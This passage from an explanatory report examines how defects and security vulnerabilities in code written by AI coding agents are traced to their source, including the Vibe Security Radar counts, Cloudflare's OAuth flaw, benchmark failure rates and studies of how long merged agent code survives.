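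The human side of the comparison also includes automated and apparently AI-assisted work. In their later study, Rahman and colleagues examined 200 pull requests that AIDev lists as human. About 21% came from automatic tools such as dependency updaters, though these contributed very few lines. Another 5.5% showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description. Any AI help that left no sign would add to that share.

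Claude Code traced defects to the right commit 77% of the time, and an agent made all the substantive changes in 67% of the pull requests that carry its name. Multiplying these rates suggests that both conditions hold about half the time. With the original SZZ algorithm's precision of 0.28 instead of 77%, they hold less than a fifth of the time. These are only rough estimates, because the figures come from different samples and may not be independent. A person can do much better by examining the history of a single important bug, but nobody has time to do this for thousands of bugs.

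Missing signs of authorship could also distort comparisons between agents. Devin usually works under its own account, so a bug it causes is fairly easy to trace to it. A bug that comes from a code editor's AI suggestion will probably be attributed to the developer. An agent with its own account can therefore look worse than one without, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

### What disappears while the defect is hidden

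The librealsense fault surfaced within weeks, when most of the evidence of its origin was probably still available. After eight months or three years, more of that evidence will be gone. Each time somebody reformats a file, moves a function or changes a name, they add another commit to trace through with `git blame`. A project's whole history can also disappear. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues had to exclude one project that was no longer public and another, elizaos/eliza, that had rewritten its history. They also could not find the merge commit on the main branch for 359 of 4,607 merged pull requests.

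The signs that an agent wrote a commit change over the years. Khosravani and Mockus first searched the October 2025 snapshot for the phrase "Generated by Replit" and found 4 commits by that agent. When they added another signature that Replit uses, they found 312,705. Anyone who investigates an old defect needs to know what the agent's signature looked like when the code was committed.

The session is the most fragile link, because it usually sits outside the repository, on a developer's computer or a vendor's server. How long it lasts depends on the tool, the contract and the settings. The lifetimes of human-written vulnerabilities give an idea of how long it would need to last. If flaws in agent-written code surface at the constant rate that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, with a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, the share of eventually fixed flaws whose session log still exists at the time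 of the fix is

$$1 - e^{-T/1501}$$

where $T$ is the number of days for which the log is kept.

| Log kept for | Flaws fixed while the log exists |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 2% |
| 90 days | 6% |
| 1 year | 22% |
| 3 years | 52% |

Ordinary bugs surface sooner. A log kept for a year would cover more than half of the kernel bugs in Qu's data, and one kept for 90 days would cover about half of the late defects that Patel and colleagues collected. A 30-day log would miss most defects of either kind.

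Many projects keep standing instructions in the repository, in a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` that the agent is supposed to read before each task. Git preserves every version of this file, so an investigator can see what the instructions were on the day of the merge, even if the request itself is gone.

Identifying the model version is a separate problem, since an agent's name rarely identifies the model behind it. The signs that Liu and colleagues give as examples, such as the account name `copilot-swe-agent[bot]`, identify only the product. In the Google study, Tran and colleagues note that developers used a changing mix of several model generations within one year. The first Claude Code commits that Khosravani and Mockus found date from March 2025. If a vulnerability in one of those commits lasted 3.0 years, the median lifetime of human-written flaws, it would be fixed in March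 2028. By then the vendor may no longer offer the model that wrote it, in which case an investigator could not test that model even with a perfect record of its version.

Colleagues can ask a developer who still works at the company why they wrote code a certain way. For code written by an agent, the nearest substitute is the session log. The developer who instructed the agent may remember the request, but perhaps not the many small decisions the agent made while carrying it out.

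### Recording authorship as the code is written

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if the tools recorded who wrote what at the time. Google does this for its own code. Its systems note the origin of each changed byte while a developer works, and Tran and colleagues used these notes to study 3.52 million code changes submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. For each line $\ell$ of the submitted code, they calculated

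$$\text{AIShare}(\ell) = \frac{\text{bytes that came from an AI tool}}{\text{all bytes whose origin is known}}$$

If a line has 40 such bytes and a developer typed 10 of them, its AI share is 0.75. A warning about that line counts as three quarters of an AI warning and one quarter of a human one. This handles mixed authorship far better than a label on the whole pull request, and it doesn't require anybody to leave a signature.

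The study's record would not be enough to trace a defect to a particular agent, because it merges code completion, chat, agents and automatic rewriting into a single AI category and does not separate the models. AI and human edits can also overlap on the same bytes, so the researchers needed rules for attributing them. A missing ownership check has no bytes to attribute, so although the record could usefully show who wrote the lines around the gap, somebody would still have to decide where the check belonged.

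Outside Google, the most detailed proposal is Cursor's *Agent Trace*, an open format for recording AI contributions to code. Cursor published version 0.1.0 in January 2026 as a draft for comment. A record can name the model, link to the conversation and list the line ranges the conversation produced. The model needs its own field because one conversation can involve several models. In one of Cursor's examples, a single conversation produced code in two files, one with an Anthropic model and the other with an OpenAI model.

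With a complete record, the librealsense search could have found the model and the conversation, not just the word "Copilot". But most of the record's fields are optional. The shortest valid record in the specification gives a file name, a range of lines and the word "ai", with no model, conversation or commit. The draft also leaves open where to store the records and what should happen to them when developers rewrite a project's history.

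*Agent Trace* doesn't replace `git blame` either. Its line numbers refer to the file as it was when the tool made the record, so tracing a current line means first running `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, then looking up the record. Old line numbers are unreliable on their own. Rahman and colleagues tested a method that looked for each line at its original number, and only 36% of the changes it reported were real. A method that followed lines through moves and renames was right 98.7% of the time. *Agent Trace* includes an optional fingerprint of the text for finding code that has moved, but editing the text changes the fingerprint.

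Cognition (2026), the company that makes Devin, supports the format. In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from teams and put the format in its "Assess" category (*Agent Trace*, 2026). The link to the conversation may be the format's weakest part, because it works only as long as the vendor keeps the conversation. To investigate a flaw three years later, a company would need to have stored its own copy.

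The Linux kernel project asks for much less. According to its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants*, a contribution made with AI help should carry a line in the form `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`. The policy shipped with Linux 7.0, as It's FOSS reports in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. Such a tag is easy to add and stays in the commit history, but it covers the whole commit and depends on the contributor's honesty.

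This record may become less detailed. In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner, in *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`, which would drop both the agent and the version. A copy of the patch on the Linux kernel mailing list carries the sign-off of Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, but the documentation for version 7.1 still has the longer form. Another proposed patch, listed by the kernel's testing service syzbot, would delete the attribution rules. Researchers could still use the short tag to compare AI-assisted commits with others, but not to tell whether one model caused more late defects than another.

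### Which part of the process was at fault

Suppose the company in the invoice example has kept everything. The log shows that the developer did not mention in the request who should be able to see which invoice. The agent left out the ownership check, and the reviewer approved the code without it. Every step can be traced, but people can still disagree about the cause. The agent should have known that invoices are private, the developer could have said so, and it was the reviewer's job to notice the missing check.

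The kernel's policy makes the human submitter fully responsible for the contribution. A project needs to know who must answer for a flaw, but knowing that doesn't help anyone prevent the next one. Cursor says *Agent Trace* does not attempt to judge the quality of AI contributions.

To get closer to the cause, the company could restore the code as it was on the day of the request and give the same model the same instructions 20 times. If the ownership check is missing in 18 of the results, the model tends to omit it, and its vendor should know. If it is missing in 2, the original result was mostly bad luck, and better review is the more promising remedy. The company could then add a sentence about privacy to the request and repeat the test. Patel and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which models given the original tasks seldom avoided the later defects but usually did once the researchers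 had described them.

That result suggests instructions matter a great deal, but it doesn't mean that the people who wrote the original requests were careless. They would have had to foresee a problem that the reviewers also missed. The experiment also requires the old code, the full instructions and access to the same model, and after three years the company may have only the code.

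## Security vulnerabilities found in agent-written code

Security flaws are easier to trace than most defects because a flaw in a published package usually gets an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, lists the affected versions, and often links to the commit that fixed it. In May 2025, SSLab, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began using advisories to look for flaws that AI coding tools had introduced. It publishes the results as the *Vibe Security Radar*, named after "vibe coding", slang for letting an AI write software and barely reading the code.

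### How the radar links a flaw to an agent

The radar loads advisories from several public databases, including GitHub's and the US government's National Vulnerability Database. It looks for the fixing commit in each advisory's links, or searches GitHub for the advisory's identifier. It then runs `git blame` on the files relevant to the flaw and checks every commit it finds for the signatures of 40 coding tools.

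According to the Vibe Security Radar's method page, a language model checks the result in two steps. It first reads the fix to identify the flaw, its cause and the files involved. It then assesses whether each commit with an agent's signature introduced the flaw or merely touched the same file. The radar drops a case if the model rates every signed commit as unrelated or an unlikely cause. The method page lists the model as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, and cautions that it may misjudge borderline cases. The ten newest cases on the dashboard of 24 March 2026 list a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as the checker.

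This check can remove false cases, but it can't recover the many real ones that the earlier steps miss. The radar had a fix for only 24% of the advisories it scanned. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) warns that tracing a fix back to the commit that introduced the vulnerability is unreliable, even for an agent. The right commit may also carry no signature.

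### What the count includes

By 20 March 2026 the radar had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. One of the earliest was a flaw in n8n-workflows, rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity, that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* rates 14 of the 74 as critical and 25 as high, and dates about 18 of them to 2025. The other 56 date from 2026, with 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March before the month had ended, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

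On 24 March the dashboard showed 78 cases among 46,831 advisories. The case count and end date were unchanged when the Italian magazine Panorama checked after mid-July for its article *Vibe Coding*. The steep rise is therefore based on three months of data, and it could reflect more agent code, older agent code or a more thorough search for flaws. Advisories of every kind were also increasing. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) count between 1,366 and 1,704 a month in GitHub's reviewed database from March to July 2026, compared with at most 422 in any month of 2025.

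Hanqing Zhao, who founded the radar, regards the 74 cases as a lower bound. His main example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant used through chat apps. It had more than 300 advisories by March, and Zhao says its developers relied heavily on AI. But they had removed most of the traces of AI use from their commits, so the radar could confirm only about 20 cases. Based on projects like this, Zhao estimates that the true total is 5 to 10 times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases.

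That estimate depends heavily on OpenClaw. If AI tools caused all 300 of its flaws, the total rises from 74 to about 354, most of the way to 400, even with no more cases in other projects. Nobody has checked who wrote the faulty code in the 280 unconfirmed cases, and other projects may strip signatures far less often. OpenClaw has since become even more of an outlier, with 629 reviewed advisories by September 2026, more than any other project in GitHub's database.

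Zhao also warns against taking the low count as a sign that AI writes safe code. He told The Register that Claude Code alone accounts for more than 4% of public GitHub commits, while the 74 cases make up only 0.17% of the advisories. He does not believe AI-written code is that much safer.

He is right that the count doesn't show this, but the gap has another possible explanation besides hidden cases. Most flaws that come to light today are older than the agents. If vulnerabilities last as long as Alexopoulos and colleagues found, only about 22% of those fixed in a given year are less than a year old. An agent that wrote 4% of the past year's code, with the same risk per line as everyone else, would then have caused less than 1% of the flaws now coming to light. The 78 cases in the later count are in that range, at about 0.7% of the advisories for which the radar had a fix to trace.

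The two percentages are close but too rough to show that agent code is as safe as human code. Claude Code's share of commits was below 4% for much of the year, and using a lower share would make its code look riskier. A commit can also contain one line or ten thousand. Unsigned code doesn't necessarily explain the gap between the percentages, since it is missing from both the 4% and the 78 cases.

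### Why Claude Code tops the list

Of the 35 cases from March, the radar attributes 27 to Claude Code, 4 to GitHub Copilot, 2 to Devin, and 1 each to Cursor and Aether. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code has the most cases mostly because it "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. Claude Code is also very widely used, with more than 15 million commits on GitHub by March.

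The tools that help fix vulnerabilities rank in a similar order. Segal and colleagues searched for agents' names in the commits that advisories cite, which are mostly fixes. Of the 448 advisories with a direct sign of an agent, Claude appears in 306, Copilot in 57 and Cursor in 42. Heavy use and reliable signatures would explain why Claude Code leads both lists, while a tendency to write insecure code would not alone explain its lead among fixes.

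False matches can also distort a ranking. Segal and colleagues had to remove 29 advisories from their data, all linked to two human contributors named Devin. That left only three advisories linked to the agent Devin. Without a manual check, the agent would have ranked among the tools with the most advisories.

A fair ranking of the tools would divide the number of flaws in each tool's code by the amount of code it wrote. This would require detecting flaws and AI-written code equally well for every tool. The radar's developers hope to recognise AI-written code by its style, without needing a signature, but programs that try this have performed poorly so far.

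### How long the flaws lasted

The radar's list gives the severity of each case and the tool involved, but not the date of the faulty commit. OpenClaw's version numbers are a partial substitute because they are dates (2026.2.19 means 19 February 2026). The table below includes every OpenClaw flaw among the ten newest cases on the 24 March dashboard. These five flaws are not a representative sample, because they come from one project and the radar attributes all of them to Claude Code.

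| Flaw | Affected releases | Time in released code |
|---|---|---|
| File download from the chat app Feishu can write outside its folder (CVE-2026-22171) | Before 2026.2.19 | At most about 12 months |
| Feishu access list trusts display names, which users can change (CVE-2026-32021) | Before 2026.2.22 | At most about 12 months |
| Empty access list for Synology's chat app admits everyone (CVE-2026-31998) | 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23 | At most 7 days |
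| Links in web searches can reach the internal network (CVE-2026-31989) | Before 2026.3.1 | At most about 12 months |
| File handling follows links out of its protected folder (CVE-2026-31990) | Before 2026.3.2 | At most about 12 months |

Only the Synology record lists a first affected release. That flaw was gone by the 1 March release at the latest, which gives the seven-day limit. The other four records use "prior to", which is much like a phrase that Blessing and colleagues found to be almost always wrong. The twelve-month limit for those flaws is based on the age of the tool, since the earliest Claude Code commits that Khosravani and Mockus found date from March 2025.

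Those limits are far below the average of about four years for human-written vulnerabilities, but coding agents are too new for the limits to be much higher. A flaw that Claude Code wrote in 2025 and that takes four years to surface won't enter the radar's data until 2029. Measuring the lags of the flaws already found would require working through each project's history.

Zhao expects flaws in AI-written code to be easier for attackers to find because models tend to repeat their mistakes. An attacker who finds a faulty pattern in one project can search for it in thousands of others, though defenders can run the same search. If Zhao is right, the flaws that agents repeat most often may surface sooner than similar human-written ones, while unusual flaws may stay hidden as long as they do now.

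### A missing check in Cloudflare's login library

A flaw in a library from the internet company Cloudflare has a better documented history. Its engineers wrote most of the library with Claude in early 2025. The library implements OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an app access to an account without handing over the password. A simplified login goes like this:

1. The app sends the user's browser to the login server, with the app's identifier and a return address.
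2. The server asks the user to approve the app. It may skip this question if the user approved the same app before.
3. The server sends the browser to the return address with a temporary code.
4. The app hands the code back to the server and receives an access token, which works like a key to the account.

Each app registers its permitted return addresses. The server must check the address in step 1 and again in step 4, but Cloudflare's library checked it only in step 4. An attacker could therefore build a web page that started a login with a trusted app's identifier and the attacker's own return address. If a victim who had already approved the app opened that page, the server could send the code straight to the attacker before the check in step 4 took place.

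According to the advisory, OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), the attack works only if the server approves returning users automatically. The library leaves that decision to the application built on it, and many applications do so. Ordinary logins worked without the missing check, so normal use would never have exposed the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-4143 Detail* rates the flaw 6.0, or medium severity.

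Careful review had not caught the missing check. According to the library's introduction, which gregorywegory quoted on Hacker News, security experts had examined every line and compared it with the relevant standards. The advisory calls this a basic, well-known mistake. It adds that the library's author knew the rule and "thought about it a lot" during the design, but forgot to make sure the check was in the code.

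In a comment that Willison (2025) quotes, the library's author says that building it with AI took a few days, and estimates that writing it by hand would have taken weeks or months. Writing the login step himself might have reminded him of the check. He accepts the blame in the advisory, though that doesn't explain why Claude left out such a standard check.

The flaw surfaced quickly. The library's author writes that he was still sceptical of AI coding in January 2025, before he started the project, and a blog post, *Reviewing Cloudflare's AI coded Workers OAuth Provider*, dates the release to March. The government database published the flaw on 30 April, when the library was less than four months old and had been public for one or two months. A login library that a large company advertises as AI-written probably attracts more scrutiny than most code. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cloudflare/Workers-Oauth-Provider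 package* (2025) describes a second flaw in the same library, a way to skip PKCE, which is an extra check that ties the temporary code to the app that asked for it.

The Cloudflare flaw is a separate example from the 74 cases because the government database published it on 30 April, one day before the radar's coverage begins. GitHub's copy of the advisory is dated 1 May.

### Why failure rates in tests don't carry over

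Tests of newly generated code produce much more alarming numbers than the radar does. Veracode, a company that sells security scanning, gives language models coding tasks in which security matters but doesn't mention security in the instructions. In July, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported that the code passed the security check 56% of the time on average. In October, Veracode (2026) reported 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scoring highest at 73%.

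The company calls the October result the first meaningful improvement since its tests began in July 2025, but some of the gain may come from a change in the models it averaged. The 62% is the plain average of the 18 models in the October ranking, whereas the July ranking had 11. The same October release gives averages of 54% for general-purpose models and 51% for specialised coding models. Both are below 62%, so they must include models outside the ranking, perhaps older ones.

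Results also varied widely by type of flaw. In October, models avoided unsafe database queries 84% of the time and weak encryption 87% of the time. They prevented cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a program in a web page that other people open, only 18% of the time. They prevented log injection, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a program's records, 13% of the time.

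Surikov, who had no commercial scanner to sell, found similar failure rates in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). He gave four Claude models 26 Python tasks covering nine common weaknesses and checked the results with two static analysis programs. Only 31% of the code from Haiku 4.5 and 54% of the code from Opus 4.8 produced no warnings. Sonnet 5 had a lower rate (35%) than the older Sonnet 4.6 (47%).

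None of these rates tells us how many exploitable flaws agents leave in software that people use. That number depends on at least three other quantities:

$$\text{exploitable flaws per change} = s \times f \times (1-c) \times r$$

Here $s$ is the share of changes that involve a risky task of the kind tested, $f$ is the failure rate on those tasks, $c$ is the share of failures that tests, scanners and reviewers catch before the merge, and $r$ is the share of uncaught failures that an attacker can reach. Veracode measures only $f$, and only on bare models, without the tools and repeated attempts that an agent has.

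Suppose that $f$ is 38%, the October failure rate. If 5% of changes involve a risky task, reviewers catch half of the failures, and an attacker can reach 30% of the rest, agents leave about 3 exploitable flaws per 1,000 changes. If 20% of changes involve a risky task, reviewers catch 20% of the failures, and an attacker can reach 60% of the rest, agents leave about 36. Both sets of inputs are invented but plausible, and the results differ by a factor of twelve.

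Scans of real projects find far fewer problems per file or change than the tests would suggest. Surikov cites a study of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub, 12.1% of which contained a weakness that a scanner could detect. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that nobody had commented on and found that 98.53% left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. That figure is based on net change, so a pull request that removes one flaw and adds another counts as unchanged. In both studies, much of the code probably had nothing to do with security.

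The tests also cover different flaws from those that surface in use. Veracode's tasks involve four types of flaw, and only one of the radar's ten newest cases, a cross-site scripting flaw in the program Anchorr, fits any of them. A model could score 100% on Veracode's test and still write the other nine flaws, most of which involve access rules, files outside a permitted folder or requests to internal networks. Cloudflare's missing check is not one of the four types either.

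### Agents that repair vulnerabilities

Agents also help to remove security flaws. Segal and colleagues collected all 35,774 reviewed advisories in GitHub's database on 23 September 2026 and searched the commits cited in them for signs of an agent. After a manual check, 469 advisories remained. In 448 of them, a cited commit included an explicit mention of an agent or AI assistance. In the other 21, the commit had only added an instruction or settings file for an agent, which doesn't show that the agent worked on the fix.

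The share of advisories with either kind of evidence grew from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026, and was between 6.4% and 9.9% in each month from July to September. The true share is probably higher, since many advisories cite no commit and many agents leave no signature. However, some of the cited commits may be tests or release notes rather than the repair, which could make these figures too high.

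Of the 469 advisories for flaws that agents worked on, about 53% were rated high or critical, compared with 50% of the other advisories from the same months. Flaws that allow requests to internal networks, like the web-search flaw in OpenClaw, and missing login checks were both about twice as common as in the other advisories. These differences may reflect the kinds of projects that adopted agents early. GitHub took about as long to review these advisories as any others, but that review concerns the notice, so it is little evidence of the fix's quality.

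Agents are linked to the fix in 448 advisories and to the flaw in 78, but these counts can't be fairly compared to judge whether agents benefit security. Fixes are much easier to attribute, because an advisory often links directly to the fix, whereas the radar has to trace the faulty commit and can easily fail to find it. The fixes also run to September and the radar's cases only to March. Most importantly, a fix reflects how people write code now, while the flaw it repairs may date from years before coding agents existed.

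The study also does not show whether the repairs worked. Surikov had models repair their own code after a security check, and between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of warning. Giving the models the scanners' findings as well reduced that share for three of the four models but raised it slightly for Sonnet 5. These were short programs written for a test, and a warning is not always a real vulnerability. But when a repair in a real project introduces a new flaw, users who install the update to fix the old flaw will also get the new one.

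## How long merged agent code lasts before it is changed

A defect can surface late only if the faulty code is still there. If developers threw agent-written code away within weeks, as some people claim, few of its defects would stay hidden for eight months, let alone four years. The claim comes largely from GitClear, a company that sells measurements of developers' work. Several research groups have since tested it by tracking agent-written code after it is merged.

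### GitClear's churn figures

GitClear (2024) defines churn as the percentage of lines reverted or updated less than two weeks after they were written. The company analysed 153 million changed lines from January 2020 to December 2023 and projected that churn in 2024 would be double its level in 2021, before AI assistants were common. GitClear's *2025 AI Assistant Code Quality Report* (2025) again found more short-term churn. The latest edition, which covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026, is less alarming about churn. In LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, calls it encouraging that churn had risen "only somewhat".

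These trends cover all code, whether people or AI wrote it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that GitClear had no better signal of AI use than the date, so it compared the years before Copilot with the years after. LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), a set of slides with GitClear's data, takes its AI adoption figures from developer surveys. Other changes in the industry over those years could also have raised churn.

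Even if AI did cause the rise, the total doesn't show whether people were rewriting AI or human code. Suppose churn at a company rises from 4% to 5% while AI comes to write a quarter of the new lines. Churn might be 8% for AI lines and still 4% for human lines, or it might be 5% for both because everyone is now more rushed.

Bowley, in *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*, notes that only 20% of the lines developers modified were more than a month old, according to the 2025 edition. This figure measures the age of edited lines, not how quickly new code is changed. When a team starts to write twice as much code, more of its edits will fall on recent lines, even if each line is no more likely to change than before.

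*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) comes closer to measuring how long agent code lasts, because it links churn to how much each developer used Cursor, GitHub Copilot or Claude Code. The data cover 2,172 developer-weeks at companies between September and December 2025. The last column below shows Harding's churn figures divided by the commit counts.

| Developers | Churned lines a week | Commits a week | Churned lines per commit |
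|---|---|---|---|
| AI non-users | 9 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Regular users | 87 | 22.5 | 3.9 |
| Power users | 173 | 61 | 2.8 |

The ninefold gap is in the number of churned lines, although Harding describes it as a "9x higher rate". Regular AI users also produced far more code. Their output was 4.2 times that of non-users on Harding's composite measure, so they had about twice as much churn for the same output. The heaviest users had less churn per commit than regular users. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI use directly drives churn, although the group of heaviest users was small and commits vary in size.

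The data also do not show which of the churned lines an AI wrote. Harding points out that heavy users are often senior developers or work at startups, and that churn can come from an unsettled product plan as well as from bad code. Some of the churn may come from senior developers revising rough AI output before review. If so, the discarded lines never reached the shared code and could not cause defects there months later.

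### Following each line after the merge

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tested what they call the "disposable code hypothesis". They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests, merged into 215 open-source repositories between December 2024 and July 2025, and recorded when someone first changed or deleted each line. Tracking ended on 31 December 2025, so every line had at least five months of follow-up. They left out third-party and machine-generated files, compared agent lines with human lines in the same repository, and gave every pull request equal weight.

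Within 14 days of the merge, developers had changed 8.3% of the lines from supervised agents (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), 12.0% of the lines from Devin and 9.6% of the human lines. A developer normally directs the supervised agents, whereas Devin takes on whole tasks. Over the full period, the hazard ratio for all agents together was 0.83, so at any moment an agent line was about 17% less likely to change than a human line of the same age. By the end of 2025, developers had changed 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines.

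In the first two weeks, merged agent code and human code changed at practically the same rate, with a hazard ratio of 1.01. The gap appeared later, with a ratio of 0.85 from then until day 90 and 0.65 after that. GitClear also uses a two-week window, but counts from when a developer writes the line, not when the project merges it.

This is good evidence that developers do not throw merged agent code away, but weaker evidence that agent code lasts longer than human code. The difference came from Copilot (ratio 0.75) and Codex (0.69), while Devin (0.95) was close to the human level. The supervised agents' pull requests were also newer, with a median merge date of 18 June against 9 April for the human ones, so their later months fell in a different part of the year. When Rahman and colleagues kept only pull requests merged from mid-May on, Devin's ratio dropped to 0.61. Comparing code only within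 the same repository and month raised the supervised agents' ratio to 0.96, though few repositories had both kinds of code in one month.

Agents also work on different files from humans. Tests made up 35.6% of the supervised agents' lines but 24.1% of the human lines, and developers change tests less often than other code. Adjusting for the kind of file and its recent history removed about a quarter of the overall difference.

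### Studies that found something else

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found the opposite. Human commits kept all their added lines slightly more often than commits by Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin or Google's Jules. As Rahman and colleagues describe the study, it took the first commit of each pull request and checked whether the added lines were still intact after three days, one week and three weeks.

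Large commits are less likely than small ones to survive in full, because they have more lines that could change. Suppose that every line, whoever wrote it, independently has a 1% chance of changing within three weeks. A change of 52 lines then survives in full 59% of the time, and a change of 76 lines only 47%. Those are the median sizes of human and Copilot pull requests in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), where every agent's median was above the human one. First commits may differ in size from whole pull requests, but this kind of gap in survival could arise even if agent and human lines were equally durable.

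Kraishan's own result varies by agent. The study covers 26,283 merged pull requests, each with a 90-day follow-up, and measures churn differently from GitClear. It counts the later commits that touch the pull request's most-changed file and divides by the number of lines that the pull request changed:

$$\text{churn} = 100 \times \frac{\text{follow-up commits to the most-changed file}}{\text{lines changed by the pull request}}$$

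Claude Code had by far the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 against 5.3 for people. Copilot and Cursor also had lower churn than people, and Codex and Devin had about the same.

Claude Code's figure is low mostly because the measure divides by lines changed, and its median pull request changed 495 lines, against 52 for a human one. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 2.5 follow-up commits for Claude Code and 2.8 for people. Kraishan likewise reports a negligible difference in the raw number of commits. A large pull request spread over many files will score well on this measure even if developers rewrite much of it, because the formula covers only one file.

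The study also found that within 90 days, 6.1% of Codex's pull requests had a follow-up commit whose message suggested a revert, compared with 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ clearly from people. The search covered every commit to the most-changed file, so it may have counted reverts of other people's work on that file. Codex's lower rate may also partly reflect the projects it worked in, because only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from the same repositories as the human ones.

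### 88 versions of one analysis

The studies used different data, periods and methods, any of which could explain why they disagree. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026), Rahman and colleagues varied only the method, running 88 versions of the survival analysis on the code from their earlier study. The versions differ in how they follow a line through later commits, which files they include, and whether they count lines, pull requests or blocks of neighbouring lines. Some count any edit as a change, while others ignore edits that only alter names, values or formatting. Half compare agent code with human code from all repositories, and half only with human code from the same repository. Each comparison has 22 versions for the supervised agents and 22 for Devin.

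The choice of what to count matters because a few pull requests are enormous. In this invented example, an agent and a group of people each contribute ten pull requests and 1,000 lines:

| Code | Lines added | Lines changed later | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's one large pull request | 910 | 55 | 6% |
| Agent's nine small ones (10 lines each) | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| Ten human ones (100 lines each) | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

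Developers changed 10% of the agent's lines and 20% of the human lines, so the agent's typical line seems to last longer. A second calculation, also correct, gives each pull request equal weight. The average is then 46% for the agent and still 20% for humans, so the agent's typical contribution seems not to last as long.

A single pull request to the pdfme project added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the study, and developers changed only 4.8% of them. Compared with human code from all repositories, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when each line had equal weight, 1.19 when each pull request did, and 1.56 when each block did. Removing the pdfme pull request raised the line-weighted ratio from 0.90 to 1.42.

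The second problem is that lines changed together are not independent evidence. Suppose an agent writes four projects and people write another four, each with 1,000 new lines. Developers later change 100 lines in each project except one of the agent's, where the owner drops a feature and deletes 800 lines in one commit. The share of lines changed is then 27.5% for the agent and 10% for people, and that one commit accounts for the difference of 17.5 percentage points.

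The 800 deletions all came from one decision to drop a feature, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Calculated from the eight projects, the standard error of that difference is 17.5 points, as large as the difference itself. Treating every line as independent would give a standard error of less than one point and make the result look conclusive. The project that dropped a feature was just as likely to be one of the human ones, in which case people's code would have looked short-lived.

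In the real data, treating lines as independent made the margins of error for Devin about 50 times too narrow. Rahman and colleagues therefore calculated the margins in three ways, by treating lines as independent, grouping them by pull request, and grouping them by repository. Each row of the table shows the number of versions, out of 22, in which agent code lasted longer than human code, did not differ from it, or changed sooner.

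| Comparison with human code | Lines independent | Grouped by pull request | Grouped by repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, all repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 0 / 13 / 9 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, same repository | 11 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 20 / 1 | 0 / 22 / 0 |
| Supervised agents, all repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised agents, same repository | 21 / 0 / 1 | 12 / 9 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |

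Across all repositories, 15 of the 22 versions of the Devin analysis give a "changed sooner" result if lines are treated as independent, but only 3 do if errors are grouped by repository. To see what chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled the labels "Devin" and "human" among the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analysis. About 35% of the shuffles gave at least 3 "sooner" results with errors grouped by repository, and almost 9% gave at least 15 with lines treated as independent.

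Grouping by repository is the right choice, since lines in one project often change in the same commit. It also shows that the data provide little evidence about Devin, because only 31 repositories contained both Devin and human code. With so few, the same-repository comparison could reliably detect only a roughly threefold difference in either direction. Its main estimate is consistent with anything from Devin's lines changing 59% less often than human lines to their changing twice as often. The 22 results of "no difference" therefore don't show that the two kinds of code last equally long.

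The result for supervised agents holds up better. For these agents, 42 of the 44 estimates are below 1, and shuffling the labels rarely produced as many "lasted longer" results. The only "sooner" result in the last column comes from a version that follows lines by their original line number, which is unreliable. Most of the effect comes from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same repositories.

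There is too little data on the other supervised agents. Cursor's hazard ratio was 1.81 in the earlier study, which weighted each pull request equally, and 0.38 in the new one, which weighted each line equally. The sample included only 44 pull requests from Cursor and 31 from Claude Code. All the code dates from before August 2025, so the study can't show how long code from newer models lasts.

Rahman and colleagues also applied the other studies' designs to their own data, as closely as they could. With a three-week window like that of Popescu and colleagues, 91.7% of human lines were still unchanged, compared with 96.1% of Copilot's, 93.2% of Codex's, 88.6% of Devin's, 81.8% of Claude Code's and 77.2% of Cursor's. But when they compared code only within the same repository, only Copilot differed from people, and its lines lasted longer. With Kraishan's measure, the differences between agents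 and people disappeared once the analysis accounted for the repository. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared code within repositories from the start and found similar overall rates of change for agent and human code.

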